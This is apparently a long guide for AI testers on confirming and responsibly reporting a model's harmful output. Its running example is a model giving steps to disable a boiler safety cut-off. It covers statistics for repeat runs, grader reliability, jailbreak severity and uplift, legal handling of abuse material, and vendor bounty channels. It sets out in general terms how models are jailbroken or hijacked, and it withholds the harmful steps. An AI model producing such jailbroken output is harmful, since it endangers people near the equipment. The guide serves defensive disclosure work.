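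The firm should record an empty reply separately from a refusal. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological questions. Three Claude models returned nothing, with no error message, in 68% to 79% of turns. Jin and colleagues attribute this to filtering between the model and the customer. A provider investigating the boiler answer would want to know whether the model refused or a filter removed its reply, because the repair would be in a different part of the system.

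### Repeat the request in fresh sessions

Each repeat should start a new conversation, because a model's answer depends on the messages before it. If the finding took several messages, one run means the whole exchange, since sending only the last message again would be a different test. In one of Jin and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro first gave a 20-character refusal but supplied a complete protocol by the fifth round.

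Some programmes require a finding to meet a minimum level of reliability. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, which covers attacks that use planted text to hijack an AI agent (a model that takes actions, such as browsing). The hijack must work at least 50% of the time, but OpenAI doesn't say how many runs a reporter needs. Jailbreaks are outside this bounty, so the 50% threshold wouldn't apply to the boiler answer, but it is a convenient figure for showing what repeated runs can prove.

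Say the firm repeats the request 20 times and the model complies 12 times. That is 60%, above the bar, but a model that complies only 45% of the time would still do so in 12 or more of 20 runs about 13% of the time. The firm needs a range of true rates that fit its result. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, gives one. For an observed share *p* in *n* runs, it runs between the two values of

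(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Over many repeated experiments, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

If the true rate is *r*, the observed share over *n* runs typically differs from it by about √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), the standard error. The interval contains every *r* within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, and solving for *r* gives the formula. To check the 50% bar, the firm can set *r* to 0.5. With 20 runs, 1.96 standard errors come to 0.219. The observed 0.60 is only 0.10 away from 0.50, so the firm can't rule out a true rate of 50%, or one somewhat below it. With 100 runs, the margin shrinks to 0.098, and 0.60 is just far enough from 0.50 to rule out a true rate of 50%.

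| Harmful answers in fresh runs | Observed share | 95% Wilson interval | Shows at least 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% | No |
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% | Yes |
| 59 of 99 | 59.6% | 49.7% to 68.7% | No |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50.2% to 69.1% | Yes |

The firm must not count the run that produced the original answer, because it picked that run for having succeeded. If testers try 50 differently worded requests once each, and each has a 2% chance of getting a forbidden answer, there is a 64% chance that at least one works. A request that works will then have a record of one success in one run, despite its 2% chance. Counting the original success can also change a close result. In the table, 59 successes in 99 fresh runs don't put the whole interval above 50%, but adding the original makes it 60 in 100, which does. Stopping as soon as the interval is above 50% introduces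 a similar bias, so the firm should fix the number of runs before it starts.

The firm should also decide in advance how to count empty replies. If the 20 runs produced 12 harmful answers, 3 refusals and 5 empty replies, leaving out the empty ones gives 12 of 15, with an interval of 55% to 93%, which is above the threshold. Customers encounter the filter as well as the model, so 12 of 20 describes the service better. The firm can report both, along with the raw counts.

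The formula assumes that the runs are independent and the rate is constant. If the provider updates the model partway through, or a reseller returns a stored answer, 100 runs provide less information than they appear to.

A low rate doesn't prove that a finding is harmless. If none of 20 repeats produces the harmful output, the confidence interval for its true rate still extends to 16%. An output with a 5% chance of appearing on each attempt has about a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 attempts.

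### Have a qualified person judge the answer

A model can comply confidently and still be wrong, so someone who knows boilers has to read the answer. If the boiler instructions wouldn't work, the firm should still report that the model broke the provider's rule, but it shouldn't describe the answer as usable instructions for sabotage.

Automated graders, which are language models that score another model's answers, can process hundreds of answers cheaply but often miss errors of fact. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) tested five grading methods, all run on the same Gemini model, on 154 answers from an earlier experiment in which models had chosen to answer inaccurately instead of refusing. The methods labelled between 57% and 96% of these answers as successful jailbreaks. Some of those verdicts may have been right, because nobody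 independently checked that every answer contained an error.

Wu and colleagues built a stricter grader that splits an answer into steps, looks each one up on the web and checks their order. It still accepted 42% of the 154 answers. For three of the four public benchmarks they tested it on, it rejected between 22% and 51% of the sampled answers that the benchmark had recorded as successful jailbreaks. When they rearranged the steps in ordinary how-to guides so that the procedures wouldn't work, one existing grading method changed its verdict in only 1.5% of cases.

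#### Graders compared with experts

Jin and colleagues compared a grader with three specialists in chemical and biological safety. Each specialist scored 50 conversations for how well the model resisted pressure and 50 answers for how harmful they were, without seeing the model's name or the grader's score. The specialists agreed closely with one another. The grader ranked the items in a broadly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for resistance and 0.63 for harm, where 1 means an identical order.

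Its scores were much further off. On 100-point scales, the grader's scores averaged 23.8 points higher than the specialists' for resistance and 18.4 points higher for harm. It therefore overstated both how well models resisted and how harmful their outputs were. The gap on resistance was widest for the conversations the specialists considered least safe. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current one might do better. A firm could reasonably use such a grader to decide which answers an expert reads first, but not to put a severity score in a report.

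A simple agreement percentage can make a grader look better than it is. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts judged 100 counselling dialogues as harmful or not, and the grader agreed with their shared verdicts 77.9% of the time. But because the grader and the experts both considered most of the dialogues harmful, chance alone would have produced about 66% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance a grader achieves, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement. The grader's kappa was only 0.342.

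#### Graders compared with other people

Most of the larger comparisons between human labels and automated graders use non-specialists. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated graders with human labels on 6,642 answers from four openly available models under five kinds of attack. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the graders did only slightly better than chance on average. Using several graders didn't solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

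This test is harder than everyday grading because the sample contained only answers that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. The labellers were also judging whether the model complied, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful. The study is therefore weak evidence of how well graders do on ordinary traffic. It is more relevant to the invented firm, which also noticed its answer because it looked harmful.

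Graders can do much better on a more representative sample. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which tests models that handle sound and images, sampled 500 answers in proportion to the models and input types it covered. The majority verdict of five graders matched that of three trained annotators 92.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82, about the same as the annotators' agreement with one another (0.84).

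Graders err in both directions, so a firm can't correct for this by raising or lowering every score. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person labelled 618 mostly difficult answers without seeing the grader's verdict. That person agreed with 85% of the grader's reports of successful attacks, but the grader missed 31% of the attacks the person counted as successful. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as a different answer style could raise the share of harmful answers a grader missed by up to 24 percentage points.

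How well graders detect harm also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that graders were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better with explicit content such as violence. Boiler instructions are probably closer to the regulated advice, because the danger depends on technical details, not tone.

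#### What this means for the firm

A qualified person should read in full every answer the report relies on, and ideally a second person should do the same independently. Even in Jin and colleagues' close-knit panel, one specialist's average scores were roughly 7 to 12 points below the others'.

Findings from automated searches need particularly careful checking. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* generates up to 10,000 answers to a request and keeps the one a grader rates most harmful. With that many attempts, the search is likely to find harmless answers that the grader misjudges as well as harmful ones. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after correction for false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

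Sending the answers to another company's model for grading discloses the finding to that company. In the same study, submitting harmful requests for judgment also frequently led to account suspensions. A grader that runs on the firm's own computers avoids both problems.

### Look for earlier reports

The firm has already searched the provider's documentation and the published research, and it can also search public collections such as the AI Incident Database. It should search for the general subject and never paste the harmful answer into a search engine or another company's chatbot. Even if these searches find nothing, the provider may have a private record of the problem.

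The firm should still report a jailbreak that is already public. One stated aim of Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty is to give people a central channel for reporting publicly available jailbreaks. A public jailbreak is a less novel finding, but it can pose a more urgent risk because anyone can copy it.

### Four questions about severity

The firm can now describe how serious the finding is by answering four questions, which cover most of what a provider needs to know. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks uses four similar measures.

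#### How broad is the failure?

Anthropic distinguishes a universal jailbreak, which reliably works across a wide range of requests, from a narrow one, which depends on a particular question or context. The distinction matters because a person planning serious harm usually needs answers to many questions.

The firm can begin with the results it already has. Before it found the boiler answer, its ordinary test plan had included 30 requests about sabotaging other equipment, and the model refused 29. This suggests the failure is narrow, but those requests were worded differently, and the boiler wording might also work for other machines. The firm should report the 30 results and either leave further testing to the provider or ask for permission to run a short list of questions the provider has chosen.

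#### How detailed and accurate is the answer?

The firm shortened the answers in its 100 repeat runs, and the model began to comply in 60 of them. The firm then collected ten complete answers for a boiler engineer to review. Seven gave the right steps in a workable order, and three contained a mistake that would have left the cut-off working.

If complete answers follow the same pattern, about 42% of requests produce working instructions (60% multiplied by 70%). That figure is uncertain because the 70% comes from only ten answers, and the Wilson interval for seven in ten is 40% to 89%. The firm should report the compliance and accuracy rates separately so that the provider doesn't mistake 60% for the share of answers that would work.

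#### How much uplift does it give?

Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model's answer than with what was already available. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks that only return information people can easily find with a search engine. The comparison should also include other models. In a 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5, Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reported that less capable models could find the same security holes.

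The boiler engineer finds a public service manual that contains four of the six steps. An openly downloadable model, run on the firm's own computers, gives a vague answer with one step wrong. The newly found answer therefore adds two steps and puts all six in order. It wouldn't help a trained technician, but it might help a novice a good deal.

This is an expert's estimate. Measuring uplift properly requires comparing how people perform with and without the model's help. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report includes preliminary results from an uplift trial that used a newly discovered jailbreak, but a small firm with two weeks of access can rarely organise such a trial.

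The estimate should also include a date, because an output's usefulness to attackers can change over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it before any other tool could, attackers would have gained a large advantage. The same output would give them no advantage today, because every scanner detects the vulnerability.

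#### How easily could others repeat it?

How serious a finding is depends on the skill, access and number of attempts someone would need to reproduce it, and on whether the method is already public. The boiler request uses plain wording, works from an ordinary account and succeeds more than half the time. The firm found no public copy of the wording, but a curious customer could use it by accident.

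Retrying helps less if the user can't recognise a working answer. The engineer could pick out the three faulty procedures, but a novice probably couldn't. Under Anthropic's draft scale, this is a reason to rate an attacker's gain lower, because the attacker still has to supply the expert judgment.

The firm found that the failure looks narrow, the instructions are often accurate, the uplift is real but mostly for novices, and the failure is easy to repeat. It should give the provider all four findings, with the evidence for each, rather than a single rating such as "critical". A provider might fix a narrow failure with a small change to a filter, but a single rating would hide the breadth result it needs to make that decision.

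## Handling output that is dangerous or illegal to keep

The testing firm can probably hold the boiler answer lawfully while it prepares a report. Saving a copy of some other outputs, or sending them to the provider, may itself be a crime. The clearest case is child sexual abuse material, which includes images generated by a model.

### Strict liability

Longpre and colleagues apply the term "strict liability" to flaw reports that involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. It means that the prosecution doesn't have to prove a guilty state of mind for some part of the offence. The term is slightly imprecise here, because US federal law, for example, punishes only knowing possession. But a tester who looks at an image and files it as evidence knows what it is, and wanting to make the model safer is not a general defence.

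Most of the advice on confirming a finding therefore doesn't apply here. One occurrence is enough to report, and the firm shouldn't save the reply, repeat the request or show the result to a second expert.

Text can be illegal to hold too, so an evaluator who tests only language models still needs a plan for handling illegal output. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland it is already an offence to possess "any item that contains advice or guidance about abusing children sexually", as the Home Office explains in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

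### What to do on meeting it

1. Stop the test, including automated runs, and pause any backup or folder syncing that would copy the output elsewhere.
2. Write down the time, the model, the account and the provider's request number. Don't take a screenshot, forward the output or ask a colleague for an opinion.
3. Call a criminal lawyer the same day. Keeping the file may be illegal possession, and deleting it without advice may look like destroying evidence.
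4. Report it to the police or a hotline, and follow their instructions on whether to preserve or delete the file.
5. Tell the provider that the numbered request returned suspected child sexual abuse material. Attach nothing.

In the United States, the main reporting point is the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In the UK, it is the Internet Watch Foundation, which assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2024 and 2025, according to the Home Office factsheet. INHOPE, an international network of hotlines, lists those in other countries. Hotlines deal mainly with material at a web address, so if the only copy is on the firm's computer, the lawyer should speak to the police before anyone sends a file.

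Taking a screenshot of an illegal image creates another copy, and attaching it to an ordinary report distributes it. The provider's triage staff would then possess the image, as might a bounty platform, the reseller and the email providers involved. Sending the request number instead avoids this if the provider keeps logs, because its staff can find the output in their own records and handle it under their own legal procedures. If nobody kept logs, the provider may have only a description to work from, which makes the problem harder to fix but doesn't justify sending the image.

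Few reporting forms include warnings about any of this. Longpre and colleagues compare 12 reporting systems in a table and mark only one, the AI Incident Database, as giving guidance on child sexual abuse material. They also note that Google's vulnerability programme directs researchers to a separate form for reporting illegal content. The table doesn't count that as guidance, so it slightly understates the help available.

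The first stage of the FLARE-AI form includes a yes-or-no question about child sexual abuse material. Anyone who answers yes gets directions to the appropriate authorities and can't continue to normal submission. Stopping these submissions matters more for FLARE-AI than for an ordinary form because it can send one report to dozens of organisations. The question doesn't cover other illegal content, so reporters have to recognise that themselves.

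### Whether anyone may test for it lawfully

#### United Kingdom

The UK Home Office explained in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when testing whether a model could produce child abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images of people who hadn't consented. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* now lets the Secretary of State make regulations that create defences for people "authorised by the Secretary of State" to carry out such tests, but the section doesn't by itself permit anyone to test.

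Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only creates a power to make regulations. A tester has no defence under it until Parliament has approved the regulations and the Secretary of State has authorised that tester. A tester who can't show both should assume the ordinary offences apply in full.

The Act doesn't specify who qualifies. The campaign group CARE expected the testers to be technology companies and child protection charities (*Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse*, 2025). The memorandum adds that ministers could authorise government staff. Section 111 doesn't limit testing to a model's own developer, so ministers could authorise an independent firm, but the firm wouldn't be entitled to authorisation.

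Authorisation may also come with fees, and with fines for breaking its conditions. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a minister promised the House of Lords "strict mandatory operational safeguards". The regulations could also cover sending evidence, because the offences listed in section 112 include distributing indecent images of children. Recipients would need their own defence.

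Section 72 of the Act, which was not in force in late August 2026, could also affect the requests themselves. It creates an offence of making or possessing a "thing" made or adapted to create, or help create, child abuse images. A "thing" includes "information in electronic form". The Home Office says the target is offenders who optimise models for this purpose, not AI developers. Read literally, though, the definition might cover a saved jailbreak that makes an ordinary image model produce such material. A firm should ask its lawyer before storing one.

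#### United States

The general US child pornography statutes cover images of real children and some computer-generated ones. A separate statute, section 1466A, expressly covers computer-generated images, but only if they are legally obscene. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that Congress added the obscenity requirement after the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban in 2002, and that the requirement doesn't make an image legal just because no real child appears in it. A court decides whether an image is obscene, so a tester can't settle that by looking at the image.

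Federal law has a narrow defence for someone who possesses fewer than three images. To use it, they must promptly either take reasonable steps to destroy the images or report them to law enforcement and give officers access, without letting anyone else see them. A tester who emails an image to the provider could lose this defence. The defence also covers only possession, so it wouldn't clearly help someone who deliberately asked the model to make the image.

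Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argues that current law doesn't adequately protect well-meaning testers from prosecution, which scares companies away from testing. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her argument from a *New York Times* article. Stanford research recommends that Congress create a safe harbor for such testing, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The Justice Department's 2022 promise about good-faith security research doesn't provide this protection, because it concerns only the computer hacking statute.

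The Tech Coalition's industry guide, *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, advises companies to make their tests realistic while staying within the law. These aims conflict when testing for child sexual abuse imagery, because the most realistic test is to ask the model for an illegal image.

#### European Union

EU countries write their own criminal law on child sexual abuse within limits set by a 2011 directive. Germany punishes generating, possessing and distributing child sexual abuse material, according to *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The directive requires countries to punish acts committed "without right". According to its preamble, this wording lets them provide defences, for example for scientific purposes. A tester would therefore have to find an exemption in the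 law of each country involved, since authorisation from a British minister wouldn't protect them in Germany.

### Output that is lawful to hold but hazardous

Detailed biological or chemical instructions are usually lawful to possess, but there are exceptions. In the UK, for example, holding information likely to be useful to a terrorist is an offence unless the person has a reasonable excuse. Sending weapons-related technical detail abroad may also require an export licence. An evaluator who expects such answers should get legal advice on possession and export rules before testing starts.

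The boiler firm should first find every copy of its ten complete answers and 100 shortened ones. Copies may be in the testing software's logs, a shared folder, the engineer's laptop and last night's backup. The firm should move the answers to one encrypted store that only two named people can open, record each time someone opens it, and delete all other copies. The engineer can read the answers there instead of receiving them by email.

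The engineer's notes need the same protection, because a note that corrects the mistake in one of the three faulty answers is more dangerous than the answer itself.

The first report should describe the finding without enabling anyone to use it. The firm could write that the model gave six steps for disabling a safety device on an industrial boiler, and that an engineer judged seven of ten complete answers workable. The report should leave out the steps and the exact request. Until the flaw is fixed, anyone with the request can get a new answer from the model, so the request is nearly as sensitive as the answer.

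| Item | First report | Later, by the agreed channel | After the provider confirms a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, settings, times, request numbers | Include | Already sent | Keep |
| Run counts and severity findings | Include | Already sent | Keep |
| Exact request | Leave out | Send | Keep encrypted until the last retest, then delete |
| Complete answers | Leave out | Send one or two if the provider can't retrieve them | Delete on the agreed date |
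| Engineer's notes | Summarise | Send only what the provider needs | Delete anything that repeats or corrects the steps |

The provider should say who will receive the sensitive items and how. The recipient can publish an encryption key, which the firm checks by phone and then uses to encrypt the file so that only the recipient can open it. An upload area that the provider controls also works. Ordinary email and bounty tickets are poor choices because more people can usually read them than the sender realises.

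The firm should set a deletion date when it creates the store, for example 30 days after the provider confirms a fix, with a final calendar date in case the provider never confirms one. Backups make deletion difficult, but if the firm encrypted the answers before any backup ran and kept the only key elsewhere, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable. Copies that someone has already decrypted stay readable, which is another reason to read the answers only inside the store.

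For the later retests that Cattell and colleagues recommend, the firm needs the request, the settings and a description of what counts as failure. It rarely needs the old answers, so it can delete those first.

### How much evidence the provider needs

A provider has good reasons to ask for the full text. Its staff may want to check the expert's judgment or train a filter on the model's actual answer. A vague report is also easy to dismiss, especially one from a small firm they don't know.

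Each extra copy raises the chance of a leak. For illustration, if each copy had a 1% chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* copies leaked would be 1 − 0.99*ⁿ*, which is about 3% for three copies and 18% for 20. Real leaks aren't independent, since one stolen password can open several stores. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of flaw reports attracts attackers. FLARE-AI stores no reports on its servers by default.

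The risk depends on who receives the copies as well as how many there are. If the provider already has the answer in its logs, another copy in the same secure system adds little risk, while a copy on a bounty platform that has never held the answer adds more. The firm should therefore send the request numbers first and ask whether the provider can find the answers itself.

Sometimes the provider can't retrieve the replies itself, because an account with zero data retention leaves none stored, and when a cloud company hosts the model, the developer may never have had the logs. In those cases, the firm should send one complete working answer through the agreed channel, and one faulty answer if the provider needs to check the accuracy finding. Sending all ten answers would rarely help enough to justify the extra exposure.

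If the firm sends only a sample and deletes the rest, it could struggle to defend its figures later. It can reduce this problem by keeping a cryptographic hash of each answer, a short string calculated from the file. The same file always gives the same string, and even a small change gives a different one. The provider can hash the answer in its logs to confirm that both sides mean the same text, if they use exactly the same file format. The hash can't prove that the instructions worked, so if a dispute seems likely, the two sides could agree to have a government institute or another trusted body hold one encrypted copy until they settle it.

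## Choosing where to report and writing the report

If the testing firm's contract names an emergency contact, that person should receive the report first. They know about the test, can find the firm's account, and can arrange a secure way to send the request and the answers. A tester without such a contact must choose among the provider's public channels, many of which are meant for other problems.

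### Current channels

OpenAI pays much more for flaws in its software than for harmful answers from its models. It raised its software rewards in November 2026 and now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional critical flaw, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). OpenAI (2026) offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak on biological risks.

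| Channel | What it takes | Payment | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks that answer Anthropic's biological questions | Up to $35,000 | Accepted applicants only, under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's open form | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats, from anyone | None stated | No other subjects |
| Anthropic's public bug bounty | Flaws in code and infrastructure | Yes | Excludes jailbreaks and harmful content |
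| Anthropic's safety email | Jailbreaks and similar concerns on any subject | None stated | No clear promise of a reply |
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks | $50,000, or less for a partial success | Accepted applicants only, under a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | Yes | Excludes jailbreaks, but takes some other flaws case by case |
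| OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty | Software vulnerabilities | Up to $172,000 with bonuses | Must count as a security vulnerability |
| OpenAI's content report form | Content that breaks OpenAI's policies | None stated | Few questions about technical details |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Security flaws, including three of Google's four categories of prompt attack | Yes | Sends content violations to other channels |
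| Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Mistral | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty platform for AI | Failures in any company's AI system | Yes | Adds an intermediary between tester and provider |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any company's system | None stated | 13 required fields |

A company marked "Not checked" may still have a reporting channel. Microsoft, for example, runs a bounty for AI flaws, according to the FLARE-AI paper by Longpre and colleagues. Companies often change the scope of these programmes within months, so a tester should read the current rules before sending a report.

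### Reporting to Anthropic

People have to report most harmful outputs from Anthropic's models to the company by email. Anthropic gives the address usersafety@anthropic.com in its Responsible Disclosure Policy, last updated on 14 February 2025, and modelbugbounty@anthropic.com in the rules of its public bug bounty, dated 7 May 2026.

The second address is more likely to be current. HackerOne keeps old versions of the rules for a disclosure programme that Anthropic (2026) closed to new reports in May. Those rules gave the first address in September 2024 and the second from 25 October 2024 onwards. Anthropic apparently never changed the address on its own website. Someone may still read the older inbox, so a tester could send a first report to both addresses and ask which team will handle it. Writing to both is safe only if the report leaves out the request and the answers.

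A tester who checks security.txt, a small file where many websites list contacts for reporting software flaws, would miss both addresses. Anthropic's file lists only a HackerOne form for the public bug bounty, whose rules exclude jailbreaks and harmful content.

Anthropic's model safety bounty pays more for more detailed and accurate answers, and Anthropic alone decides whether the answers reveal enough to qualify. A tester who already has a finding should ask before applying whether the non-disclosure agreement would cover work done before they joined.

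Anyone can use the open form described in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* also invites people to report universal biological jailbreaks they see on social media or public forums. Anthropic takes cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model through a separate HackerOne programme.

### Reporting to OpenAI

OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for problems that could cause harm without being security vulnerabilities. Jailbreaks are still out of scope, but OpenAI may reward other flaws that create "direct paths to user harm" and for which the company could take "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A tester who chooses the wrong bounty doesn't need to start again, because OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports between the two programmes.

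The security programme has the longer record, with rewards for 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The biological programme began as a series of short contests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) describes the spring 2026 contest, in which testers had to find one prompt that made the model answer all five of OpenAI's questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. The contest covered one model in one desktop application, and only the first complete success earned the full $25,000. The non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

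In July, OpenAI made the programme continuous and doubled the reward. After 27 July, only GPT-5.6 was in scope. OpenAI said it would tell participants about later changes, so an outsider can't be sure from the announcement which models the programme covers now.

OpenAI's security page also provides an encrypted way to report security incidents. Anyone who uses it must share their information "unconditionally", so a tester couldn't make the report depend on payment or an agreed publication date. Anthropic's disclosure rules similarly forbid testers from demanding payment for reporting a vulnerability.

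### Where the boiler answer would go

If the boiler answer had come from one of Anthropic's models, the firm would have to report it through the email address. The answer would fall outside the model safety bounty and the open form, because it isn't about biology and the failure is probably narrow. The public bug bounty excludes harmful content.

The firm would have a better chance of payment from OpenAI, but the chance still wouldn't be good. The boiler request uses plain wording, so the firm could argue that it isn't a jailbreak. The firm could also propose a small change to a filter as a discrete remedy. But people near the boiler would be at greatest risk, and they may never have used an OpenAI product, so OpenAI might decide that this isn't "user harm". The content report form would then be the natural choice.

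For serious, narrow findings outside the subjects that companies reward, the tester often has an inbox or a form to use, but no bounty and no stated deadline for a reply. In its public bounty rules, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a submission within three business days. That promise is for people who report potential vulnerabilities under those rules, so it doesn't clearly cover an email about a harmful answer.

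Companies have reasons not to pay for every report of a harmful output. Narrow failures are usually less useful to attackers than universal ones, and the DEF CON organisers found that jailbreaks could quickly become too common to reward individually. But companies can still promise to reply to reports they don't pay for, since someone has to read each one anyway to judge whether it is serious, and acknowledging it adds little work.

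From January 2027, Anthropic will give software makers 30 days to fix serious flaws that its models find before it publishes them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. If a software maker doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to contact an outside coordinator. These deadlines don't generally apply to bugs that outsiders report to Anthropic, and retraining a model may take longer than patching a program. The 15-day limit is still a reasonable guide for a tester who hears nothing, because it applies to the recipient's reply rather than the repair.

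### What a survey of 12 reporting systems found

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent systems for reporting AI problems. Four belonged to AI developers. Most of the others accept reports about any company's models:

- CERT/CC and CISA, which handle security problems
- MITRE ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI systems
- the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which are public collections of AI failures and harms
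- 0DIN
- a reporting framework from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation.

| System | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Process for sharing reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HackerOne form | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI vulnerability form | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's content form | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |
| OpenAI's security form | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
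| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | No | No |
| 0DIN | 9 | 10 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |
| AIAAIC | 9 | 10 | No | No |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | No | Yes |

Only three of the 12 allow anonymous reports. Even an anonymous report may reveal the tester to the provider, because a request number that lets the provider find the harmful answer will usually also lead to the tester's account. An independent researcher who fears losing access might want to stay anonymous, though a contracted firm has no reason to.

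Longer forms don't always collect more useful information. OpenAI's security form has seven fields and covers 11 of the kinds of information that Longpre and colleagues looked for. Its content form, where the boiler answer would more likely be reported, has at least 12 fields but covers only eight. The OECD's form covers 21 kinds with 29 fields, while MITRE's covers 19 with 53.

Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finding is already public or soon will be. Report recipients told Longpre and colleagues that this information is critical for deciding what to handle first. A tester should include it in every report, even if the form has no question about it.

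Eight of the 12 systems have a process for sharing reports with others, and nine have a route to publication, but developers rarely seem to share reports with competitors. Many of the AI researchers interviewed didn't know what reporting options existed, particularly at OpenAI and Anthropic. Others had found a flaw that affected several companies and asked where to report it. They often had to fill in several forms with much the same information.

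The survey covers some of the best-known reporting systems, so "three of 12" isn't an estimate for the whole industry. It is also becoming outdated, because Longpre and colleagues looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, before OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty and Anthropic moved its disclosure programme. Not every system is open to outside testers. Some governments use the OECD framework internally, but it has no public form yet, and the AI Incident Database collects incidents that have appeared in the news.

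#### What the experts wanted

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The experts included 14 academic researchers, nine people from AI developers, six from incident databases and four from bodies that coordinate disclosure. Most of the organisations were in North America or Europe.

The experts disagreed about how long a report should be. Security researchers wanted a short form and warned that too many required fields would discourage people from reporting. Developers wanted enough detail, including some way to identify the session, to find the fault and send it to the right team. Coordinators wanted to know who else had already received the report.

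Researchers suggested comparing reports by meaning, because many people may report the same flaw with slightly different prompts, and a system that looks only for exact copies would treat each report as new.

### How the FLARE-AI form works

Longpre and colleagues built a form called FLARE-AI in response. It accepts every kind of AI flaw, an approach they based partly on a 2025 paper also led by Longpre. The form has eight steps, and the early answers determine which later questions appear.

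The reporter first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. For the boiler finding, the answers are no, yes and no. A yes to the third question would end the normal submission.

The first two answers determine which of four types the report is: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. The boiler finding is probably a vulnerability, because someone could use it deliberately but nobody has been harmed.

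**Required information.** A report needs six items, which the boiler firm could complete as follows:

| Required item | Boiler finding |
|---|---|
| Reporter identifier | The testing firm |
| System | The model's name and version |
| Type of flaw | Harmful instructions in response to a plain request |
| Description | A summary without the six steps |
| Kind of impact | Possible physical harm |
| Time | When the firm first saw the answer |

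The paper requires a reporter identifier but makes contact details optional and allows anonymous reports. Presumably, then, the identifier needn't reveal the person's name.

**Optional details.** The full form has up to 30 fields, including session numbers, statistical results, the rule the output may have broken, and plans for publication. It asks separately about harm to individuals and harm to society, because a fault that seems minor to one person can become serious when it affects millions. An accident caused by the boiler answer, by contrast, could kill someone without affecting society as a whole.

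In response to the consultation, Longpre and colleagues changed the heading "Policy violations" to "Potential policy violations", because reporters might have read the original as an admission that they had broken the rules. They also added an "unknown" option for people who can't identify the model.

FLARE-AI turns the answers into a report in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of information so that software can read it. A second version, in JSON-LD, also records how the items are connected, such as which company develops the model. Recipients could then use software to load the report into their existing systems, though a person would still have to judge the finding.

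The sample report in the FLARE-AI paper, about a method for extracting hidden parts of OpenAI's models, also shows how structured data can mislead. The system field lists GPT-3.5-Turbo, but according to the description, the reporter extracted complete sets of values from two other models, ada and babbage. Software that read only the system field would miss both. A tester should list every affected model separately and make sure the list matches the description.

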